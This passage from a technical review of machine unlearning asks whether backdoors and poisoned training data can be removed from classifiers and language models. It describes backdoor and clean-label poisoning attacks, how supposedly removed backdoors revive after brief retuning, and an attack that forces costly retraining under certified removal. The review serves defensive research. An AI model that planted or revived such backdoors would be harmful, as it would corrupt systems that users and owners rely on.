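The proof also assumes that clean gradients are orthogonal to the backdoor shift, which is Pawelczyk and colleagues' second hypothesis applied to a different setting. If so, training on clean data cannot remove the backdoor, but a method that accurately targets the shift can remove it without harming clean accuracy.

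To support treating the tasks separately, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two stages. The network first trained for 20 epochs on all the patched pictures and a tenth of the clean ones, then for 80 epochs on all the clean pictures and 1% of the patched ones, or about 50 pictures. The attack success rate stayed high throughout the second stage while clean accuracy rose. The remaining patched pictures may have been enough to maintain the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show what 80 epochs of GD on a fully clean set would do.

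#### Reviving a removed backdoor

Zhu and colleagues checked several defences with a retuning test that Min and colleagues devised in 2024. After a defence appears to have removed a backdoor, the tester fine-tunes the model for a few epochs on one to five poisoned pictures and about ten clean ones, then measures the attack again. If the attack returns quickly, the model probably kept much of what it learned about the trigger.

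The ordinary defences used 5% of the clean training data and no information about the poison, so they had to infer or reconstruct the trigger's effect. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built an idealised version, IBU, that used real triggered pictures with their correct labels as well as the same clean data. The table gives average percentages across ten backdoor attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

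| Defence | Approach | Clean accuracy | Attack success | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.32 | 97.00 | |
| SAU | adversarial training | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| BTI-DBF | reconstructing the trigger | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| ANP | removing suspicious neurons | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BI-BAU | adversarial training guided by the two conditions | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| IBU | training on real triggers with correct labels | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |

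Zhu and colleagues propose BI-BAU, which searches for small changes to clean pictures that make the backdoored model misclassify them but preserve their original content. It then trains the model to give the correct label. The figures are for the version that doesn't need to know the attacker's target class.

The IBU result supports the idea that missing targets are a large part of the problem. Simple fine-tuning on triggers paired with the right answers nearly eliminated ten different backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by an average of three points. An owner who knows every relabelled poison could try the same thing by correcting the labels and training on the corrected examples. But IBU sometimes left a backdoor that was easy to revive. The attack success rate for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, was 2.60% after IBU and rose to 70.80% after retuning on two poisoned pictures.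 IBU also has no equivalent for targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to pair with a correct answer.

Zhu and colleagues report that clean models strongly resist retuning, but their results tables don't include a retrained baseline. The baseline is important because some attacks need very little poison. Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, reached 99.78% success with only 25 poisoned pictures, or 0.05% of the training data. If two pictures could partly implant the backdoor in a clean model, success after retuning would overstate how much of it had survived.

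If clean models resist learning the trigger as well as reported, the linear theory can't easily explain why purified models relearn it so much faster. In a network with fixed gradients, two models that give the same outputs on the retuning pictures would learn equally fast from them. A purified network that relearns a trigger much faster than a clean one must therefore differ in its outputs or in its gradients. It may still have internal features that detect the trigger. Zhu and colleagues define complete removal as matching the clean model's outputs, but in a real network that may not be enough to prevent the trigger from working again after retuning.

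BI-BAU's results are also weaker when the clean and backdoor tasks overlap. Against two attacks designed to mix the two tasks' features, it lost an average of 17.61 points of clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, retuning restored SIG, another clean-label backdoor, to 96.72%. Zhu and colleagues also chose different settings for the attacks they considered hard, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

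The two linear theories seem to differ in their predictions for such overlapping attacks. In least squares, overlap with the clean data makes λ larger, so GD corrects the error more easily. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, overlap makes the backdoor harder to isolate. Both could be true, since most of the defences Zhu and colleagues tested try to isolate the backdoor, and none was plain fine-tuning on a full retain set. Running GD against Refool, SIG and Narcissus would show whether it improves on the attacks that weaken the isolating methods.

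### Theorems on the cost of unlearning

*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) studies how much computation unlearning needs if it must come with a guarantee. The paper distinguishes between in-distribution data, which is drawn from the same distribution as the test data, and out-of-distribution data, which may differ from the test data in any way. Poison is generally out-of-distribution.

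The theoretical analysis assumes that the loss has a unique lowest point. The basic method starts from the trained model, minimises the loss on the retain set to a chosen precision, and then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference from retraining. For data from the test distribution, the method can remove a constant fraction of the training set, and that fraction doesn't depend on the number of weights. For out-of-distribution data, the method takes longer than retraining in the worst case, even when the forget set contains a single example.

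Unlearning can take more steps than retraining when poison has moved the model far from the right answer. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 numbers by gradient descent, and each step removes 10% of the remaining error. The 999 clean numbers average 0, and an attacker sets the last one to 1,000,000, which moves the estimate to 1,000. After deleting that number, the owner needs 132 steps to get from 1,000 to within 0.001 of the right answer. Retraining from a starting value of 1 takes 66 steps. This example requires the attacker to submit an extreme value, which limits on pixel changes would prevent.

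One of their theorems separates the statistical side of the problem from the computational one. It assumes that the loss on every example is μ-strongly convex and *L*-smooth, which means that its curvature is at least μ > 0 and at most *L* in every direction. Suppose the owner deletes at most *f* of *n* examples, however unusual they are. On average over clean retain sets, the excess loss on new data satisfies

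$$\text{excess on new data}\;\le\;\frac{2L}{\mu}\,(\text{excess on the retain set})+\frac{L\,\sigma_*^2}{\mu^2\,(n-f)}$$

where σ<sub>\*</sub>² is the average squared gradient of clean examples at the best weights. Only the first term depends on the forgotten examples, and the owner can reduce it with more optimisation. Under these assumptions, knowing all the poison leaves a problem of computation alone. But the bound is loose when *L*/μ is large, and strong convexity rules out the directions with λ = 0 that make clean training useless. Deep networks don't satisfy it.

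Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy that can remove a constant fraction of the data in nearly linear time, regardless of what that data looks like. It uses a robust form of gradient descent during the original training, which limits how far unusual examples can move the model. It therefore can't help an owner who trained the model in the usual way and discovers the poison afterwards.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies a limit on "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. More computation doesn't remove this limit. For models trained in several stages, each with different data and a different objective, the theory indicates that the result of local unlearning depends on the order of the stages. No local method that ignores this order can match retraining in every case.

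If two models have identical weights but different training histories, retraining each without the forget set, with its own stages in their original order, could produce two different models. In that case, a method that uses only the current weights and the forget set is wrong for at least one of them, because it returns the same result for both. In the experiments, the order of the stages also affected what a model produced in place of the forgotten text, which was sometimes a paraphrase and sometimes a different concept.

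This limit applies to GA but not directly to GD, NegGrad+ or SCRUB, which use the retain set. It also doesn't explain GA's failure on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was trained in a single stage. GPT-2 fits the conditions better, because it was pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on film reviews. But the theorem only rules out a method that always works, so GA could still have matched retraining on GPT-2.

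## What the failures imply for other uses of approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning would remove every effect of the poison, so any effect that survives proves that the method did not match retraining, regardless of why the poison is hard to remove. This proves a failure only with the settings, compute budget, model and poison that the experimenters used.

The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning turns a surviving attack into a number. Suppose an experimenter repeats a targeted attack many times, each time with a new random start. Let *q*<sub>r</sub> be the share of retrained models that call the targeted frog a ship, and *q*<sub>u</sub> the share of unlearned models that do so. The definition requires

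$$q_u\le e^{\varepsilon}q_r+\delta$$

If *q*<sub>r</sub> is 1%, *q*<sub>u</sub> is 50% and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, which is a weak guarantee. If the two shares are equal, the inequality holds even with ε = 0, so the test provides no evidence that ε is large, but it doesn't put an upper limit on ε either.

### From poison to ordinary records

The formal definition in *Position* requires an unlearning method to match retraining for every training set and every forget set within it, so a single surviving backdoor shows that a method doesn't meet the definition. But a company could make a weaker claim, for example that its method works on a few hundred ordinary photographs, and failures on poison don't refute that claim.

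Ordinary photographs are probably easier to unlearn than poison. Under the model-shift hypothesis, random clean examples move the weights less than poisoned ones do. The effects of poisoned examples also add up. If 750 examples each move the weights the same distance, the total shift is 750 times that distance when the directions match, but typically only about 27 (√750) times when they are unrelated. A method that leaves much of a coordinated attack in place could therefore still come close to the result of retraining when given 750 unrelated deletion requests, because there is little to remove.

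However, the planted-noise audits found traces of examples that were nearly harmless and had no common purpose. An ordinary photograph also has details that appear nowhere else in the training set, such as a particular background, and a model might retain traces of those too.

Averages are also a poor guide to what a deletion request requires. The person who asks for deletion may be a patient with a rare disease, whose record affects a model far more than a typical one does. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) point out that some clean examples naturally have a large influence. A company that promises deletion to everyone has to keep the promise for the people behind these examples too, and it usually doesn't know who they are.

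Legitimate data can work together as well. *Position* gives the example of a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The data may improve the model's general mathematical ability. If the developer later has to remove the data's influence, the model must lose any improvement that a model retrained without the data would lack, not just stop answering the questions in that dataset. Poisoned behaviour also appears on inputs outside the forget set, so the failures on poison are more relevant here than to the removal of a few unrelated photographs.

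The poisoning results disprove the claim that any of the tested methods works on all data, but they are only weak evidence that the methods fail on typical records. They also give model owners a reason to test the methods on typical records directly, since accuracy and simple membership tests can miss influence that remains after unlearning.

### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

People use the word "unlearning" for different aims, and the poison results don't bear on them equally. *Position* would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the standard. It gives other names to methods with other aims:

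- Suppression makes certain outputs less likely.
- Obfuscation disrupts the model's internal representations so that its answers on a topic become unreliable.
- Knowledge editing replaces one answer with another.
- Refusal training teaches the model to decline.
- Filters block outputs without changing the model.

By this classification, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression methods, since they directly lower the probability of chosen outputs. Comparing the resulting model with one retrained without the data still shows whether suppression also removed the data's influence. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), and warn that treating removal and suppression as the same thing causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

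One objection to the strict definition is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models just for comparison. *Position* replies that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, if they say what it approximates. If they have no reasonable substitute, they can call their method suppression. Another objection is that the broad use of "unlearning" is already too common to change. *Position* accepts qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise, provided each has its own standard of evidence.

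### Deleting personal data

When a person withdraws their data, unlearning methods usually aim to match a model retrained without it. The legal standard is less exact. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe the European rule as a duty to take "reasonable steps" to erase personal data. Marchant and colleagues cite draft guidance from 2020 in which the UK's data regulator said that erasure might require the owner to retrain or delete the model.

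Because the tested methods failed to remove poison, running one of them is not enough to show that other data has been removed. The failures don't show that anyone could extract a deleted record, or even that a typical record leaves a detectable trace. A company that wants to claim it has removed records needs to compare its model with models retrained without them, and to use an audit sensitive enough to detect the records before unlearning.

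Matching a retrained model may also give the person less than they want. If a home address appears both in a deleted document and on a public web page that stays in the training data, a model retrained without the document may still reveal the address. An unlearned model that does the same has not failed at unlearning. To stop the address from appearing, the company also has to suppress it in the model's output. But a model that refuses every question about the address may still be influenced by the deleted document.

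### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers who want a model to lose knowledge that could help someone build a weapon are usually trying to remove a capability, not the influence of specific documents. *Position* notes that WMDP, a well-known benchmark for this purpose, measures accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards and doesn't define a forget set from the training data. Someone has to decide whether the model should lose only detailed instructions or also related chemistry, and comparing it with a retrained model can't settle that.

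Retraining without some hazardous documents might not produce a safe model, because other documents could contain the same knowledge. So an unlearning method can make the model safe enough without matching retraining, or match retraining and still leave the model unsafe. The poisoning results are only indirect evidence about removing dangerous knowledge. They show that a behaviour can persist when ordinary tests look normal, but the retrained model is known to lack the poisoned behaviour, which may not be true of dangerous knowledge.

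Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that unlearning had supposedly removed from language models.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to distinguish hidden facts from removed ones. By their definition, a fact is gone if the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from random variation, had the fact been otherwise. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, for example, the unlearned weights should give no sign of it. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) the unlearned weights, their mutual information has to be zero:

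$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

This can be stricter than matching retraining, since a retrained model may learn the date from a document that the owner kept.

Their test works as follows.

1. Collect facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups.
2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of them, which should undo any general tendency to withhold the answers.
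4. Ask multiple-choice questions about the fifth.

If the model does much better than chance on the fifth group, the information must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 157 facts in each group. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which resembles NegGrad+; RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on the forgotten topic; and training the model on random wrong answers.

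For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same extra training. This held for all three methods when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. The ratio somewhat overstates how much survived, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. That is about 79% of the way from chance to the original score, so most of the information would still have survived.

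Facts learned in fine-tuning gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented names with random years of birth and fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning. After they corrected an early version of the dataset, which had duplicate names with different birthdays, the model regained less than 35% of its original accuracy following unlearning with gradient difference or random wrong answers. It still regained a high share after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on one group after training on the other four. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, regaining just under 35% is therefore close to what complete removal would give.

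The low score doesn't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, where training on other facts wouldn't reveal it. Deeb and Roger partly tested for this. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half, so the information had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was still 82% on others, so the unlearning had hidden those particular birthdays and not birthdays in general. The recovery test brought accuracy back to 83%. The test can therefore find selectively hidden facts, at least when they are hidden in this artificial way.

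Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learned in pretraining. But they had only one fine-tuned dataset, and its facts were random inventions, so the type of fact may matter as much as the stage of training. If the stage does matter, experiments that poison a model during fine-tuning make unlearning look easier than it would be for poison in the pretraining text. In that case, the restored facts in Llama-3 overstate how well unlearning would work on pretraining poison, and the "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 survived even though it should have been easier to remove.

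Safety may not require complete removal. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making knowledge hard enough to access could be sufficient. This is more plausible when a company keeps its model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and filter answers, than when it publishes the weights.

### Correcting errors

Suppose a software fault assigns the wrong diagnosis to 750 of a hospital's 50,000 training scans. The hospital mainly wants its classifier to give the right answers, and matching a model retrained on the other 49,250 scans is only one way to achieve that. If doctors can correct the labels, a model trained on all 50,000 scans with the corrected labels is a better standard. In *Position*'s terms, replacing a wrong answer with the right one is editing, not unlearning.

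Direct evidence is more encouraging for this use. SCRUB nearly matched retraining on swapped labels, NPO restored many facts in Llama-3, and training on real triggers with the correct answers nearly eliminated ten backdoors. The mislabelled scans are more like these cases than like targeted poisoning, because the false label is close to the mistake the model later makes.

Matching retraining is a poor aim if the hospital hasn't found all the errors. REM outscored retraining in that case. The hospital also has to measure accuracy on new scans of the affected kind, because the model may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

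Pawelczyk and colleagues also question the use of unlearning to correct bias. Their experiments didn't include a biased dataset, but bias, like poison, can affect cases outside the forget set. If a model is trained on unfair hiring decisions, for example, the harm falls on new applicants. An owner who tested the model only on the deleted records could miss it. But nobody optimised the biased records to have a lasting effect, so the bias might be easier to remove than a targeted attack.

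### Retraining and sharding

Full retraining remains the most reliable remedy when the owner knows every poisoned example. It works against any type of poison and needs no preparation beyond keeping the data and the training code.

An owner who prepares before training can sometimes retrain only part of the model. Bourtoule and colleagues developed the best-known form of sharded training, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which trains a separate sub-model on each shard of the data and has the sub-models vote on each answer. The sub-models share no updates, so a poisoned example can affect only the one trained on its shard. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and did not test it on poison. They remark that its guarantee is far stricter than is needed to repair lost accuracy.

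The saving depends on where the poison is. If *K* poisons fall at random among *N* training examples in *S* equal shards, a given shard escapes them all with probability (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The expected number of examples in the retrained shards, after deleting the poison, is

$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^K\right]-K$$

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 shards, this gives:

| Poisons | Location | Pictures to retrain on | Share of full retraining |
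|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | scattered | 11,306 | 23% |
| 20 | scattered | 32,056 | 64% |
| 60 | scattered | 47,636 | 95% |
| 750 | scattered | 49,250 | 100% |
| 750 | all in one shard | 1,750 | 3.6% |

Sharding saves no retraining when 750 poisoned examples are scattered across the shards, but it cuts retraining by a factor of 28 when they are all in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards.

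Concentrating the poison in one shard also weakens the attack before anyone discovers it. A shard of 2,500 pictures with 750 poisons may produce a badly corrupted model, but it has only one vote in 20. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data of people likely to request deletion. An owner worried about poison could instead group data by source, so that everything from one uploader or website is in the same shard. An attacker could respond by using many accounts.

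Sharding can make the combined model less accurate, because each model in it trains on less data. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, top-five accuracy (how often the true class is among the five best guesses) was about 16 points lower on average than with a single model. Averaging the models' predicted probabilities, instead of taking a vote, reduced this loss to about 12 points. Starting from a pretrained model helped more, with a loss of about four points in ordinary accuracy for ten shards on CIFAR-100.

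### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

SISA also divides each shard into slices. Training adds the slices one at a time, and the owner saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before adding each one. To delete an example, the owner goes back to the checkpoint saved before its slice was added and retrains from there. For a single deletion, this makes retraining the shard up to 1.5 times as fast on average. Slicing saves little time when the poison is scattered. With 750 poisons, 20 shards and ten slices per shard, about 98% of the shards would have poison in their first slice, so the owner would have to retrain nearly every model from the beginning.

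The same approach works without shards if the owner knows when the poison arrived and has a checkpoint from before then. Retraining from scratch with the same data order would only reproduce that checkpoint, so the owner can start there and repeat the later training without the poison. The result is as good as full retraining, provided that the poison did not influence the checkpoint or the training settings. If the poison arrived in the last 5% of training, the owner has to repeat only that 5%, which is half the compute that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed for approximate unlearning.

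Training on shuffled data rarely leaves a useful checkpoint from before the first poisoned example. With 750 of 50,000 images poisoned and batches of 128, the chance that the first two batches are both clean is 2%. Checkpoints are much more useful when training has separate stages and the poison arrived in a late one, as with the "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2. Poison in pretraining text is harder to avoid this way, unless the owner recorded the order of the data and saved a checkpoint before the first poisoned document.

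*Position* also recommends using a checkpoint saved before training on the forget set as a reference when retraining is impossible. That checkpoint lacks everything the model learned later, including from clean data, so an unlearned model may legitimately differ from it.

### Certified removal

For some convex models, the owner can calculate an update that comes with a guarantee. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, a Newton update, which is a single step that rescales the gradient of the deleted examples using the curvature of the loss. For least squares, the step is exact, so ε = 0.

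For logistic regression, the step leaves a small error, and the method hides it with noise. During training, the owner adds a random linear term to the loss, with coefficients of standard deviation σ. After each deletion, the owner updates an upper bound β on the remaining gradient, which would be zero at the retrained model:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta+\gamma\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\,\lVert X\Delta\theta\rVert$$

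Here *X* contains the retained inputs, Δθ is the change in the weights, and γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. The guarantee holds while

$$\beta\le\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\bigl(3/(2\delta)\bigr)}}$$

Once β exceeds this limit, the owner retrains from scratch and resets β to zero. More noise allows more deletions between retrainings, but too much can make the model less accurate.

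Marchant and colleagues devised a poisoning attack that makes these retrainings more frequent. The attacker changes the inputs of some training examples, within a set limit and without changing their labels, so that deleting the examples will cause a large Δθ. After training, the attacker asks the owner to delete them one by one. The attack hardly affects the model's accuracy, so the owner has no obvious warning.

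On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the owner could normally process 132 deletions before having to retrain. Under attack, this fell to about 8. Across four datasets, the attack reduced the number by 67% to 94%, and with some settings the first poisoned request triggered retraining. Marchant and colleagues report that retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. If a quick update takes one unit of time, the average time per deletion therefore rises from about 8.5 units to about 110. That is 13 times as long, but still only about a ninth of the time needed to retrain after every request.

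Removal takes more computation under this attack but is still complete, because the method retrains whenever it can no longer guarantee the result. The attack also depends on the owner handling the deletion requests separately. An owner who has identified all the poison can delete it in one batch, which triggers at most one retraining. Some simpler models, such as linear regression and naive Bayes, avoid the problem because they have exact updates whose running time doesn't depend on what the deleted data contains.

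An owner can extend certified removal to a deep network by freezing its earlier layers and training only a convex classifier on their features. The guarantee then covers only the classifier. That is enough if the frozen layers were trained on clean data, but if they were trained on the poison, its effect on them remains, as it does with EUk.
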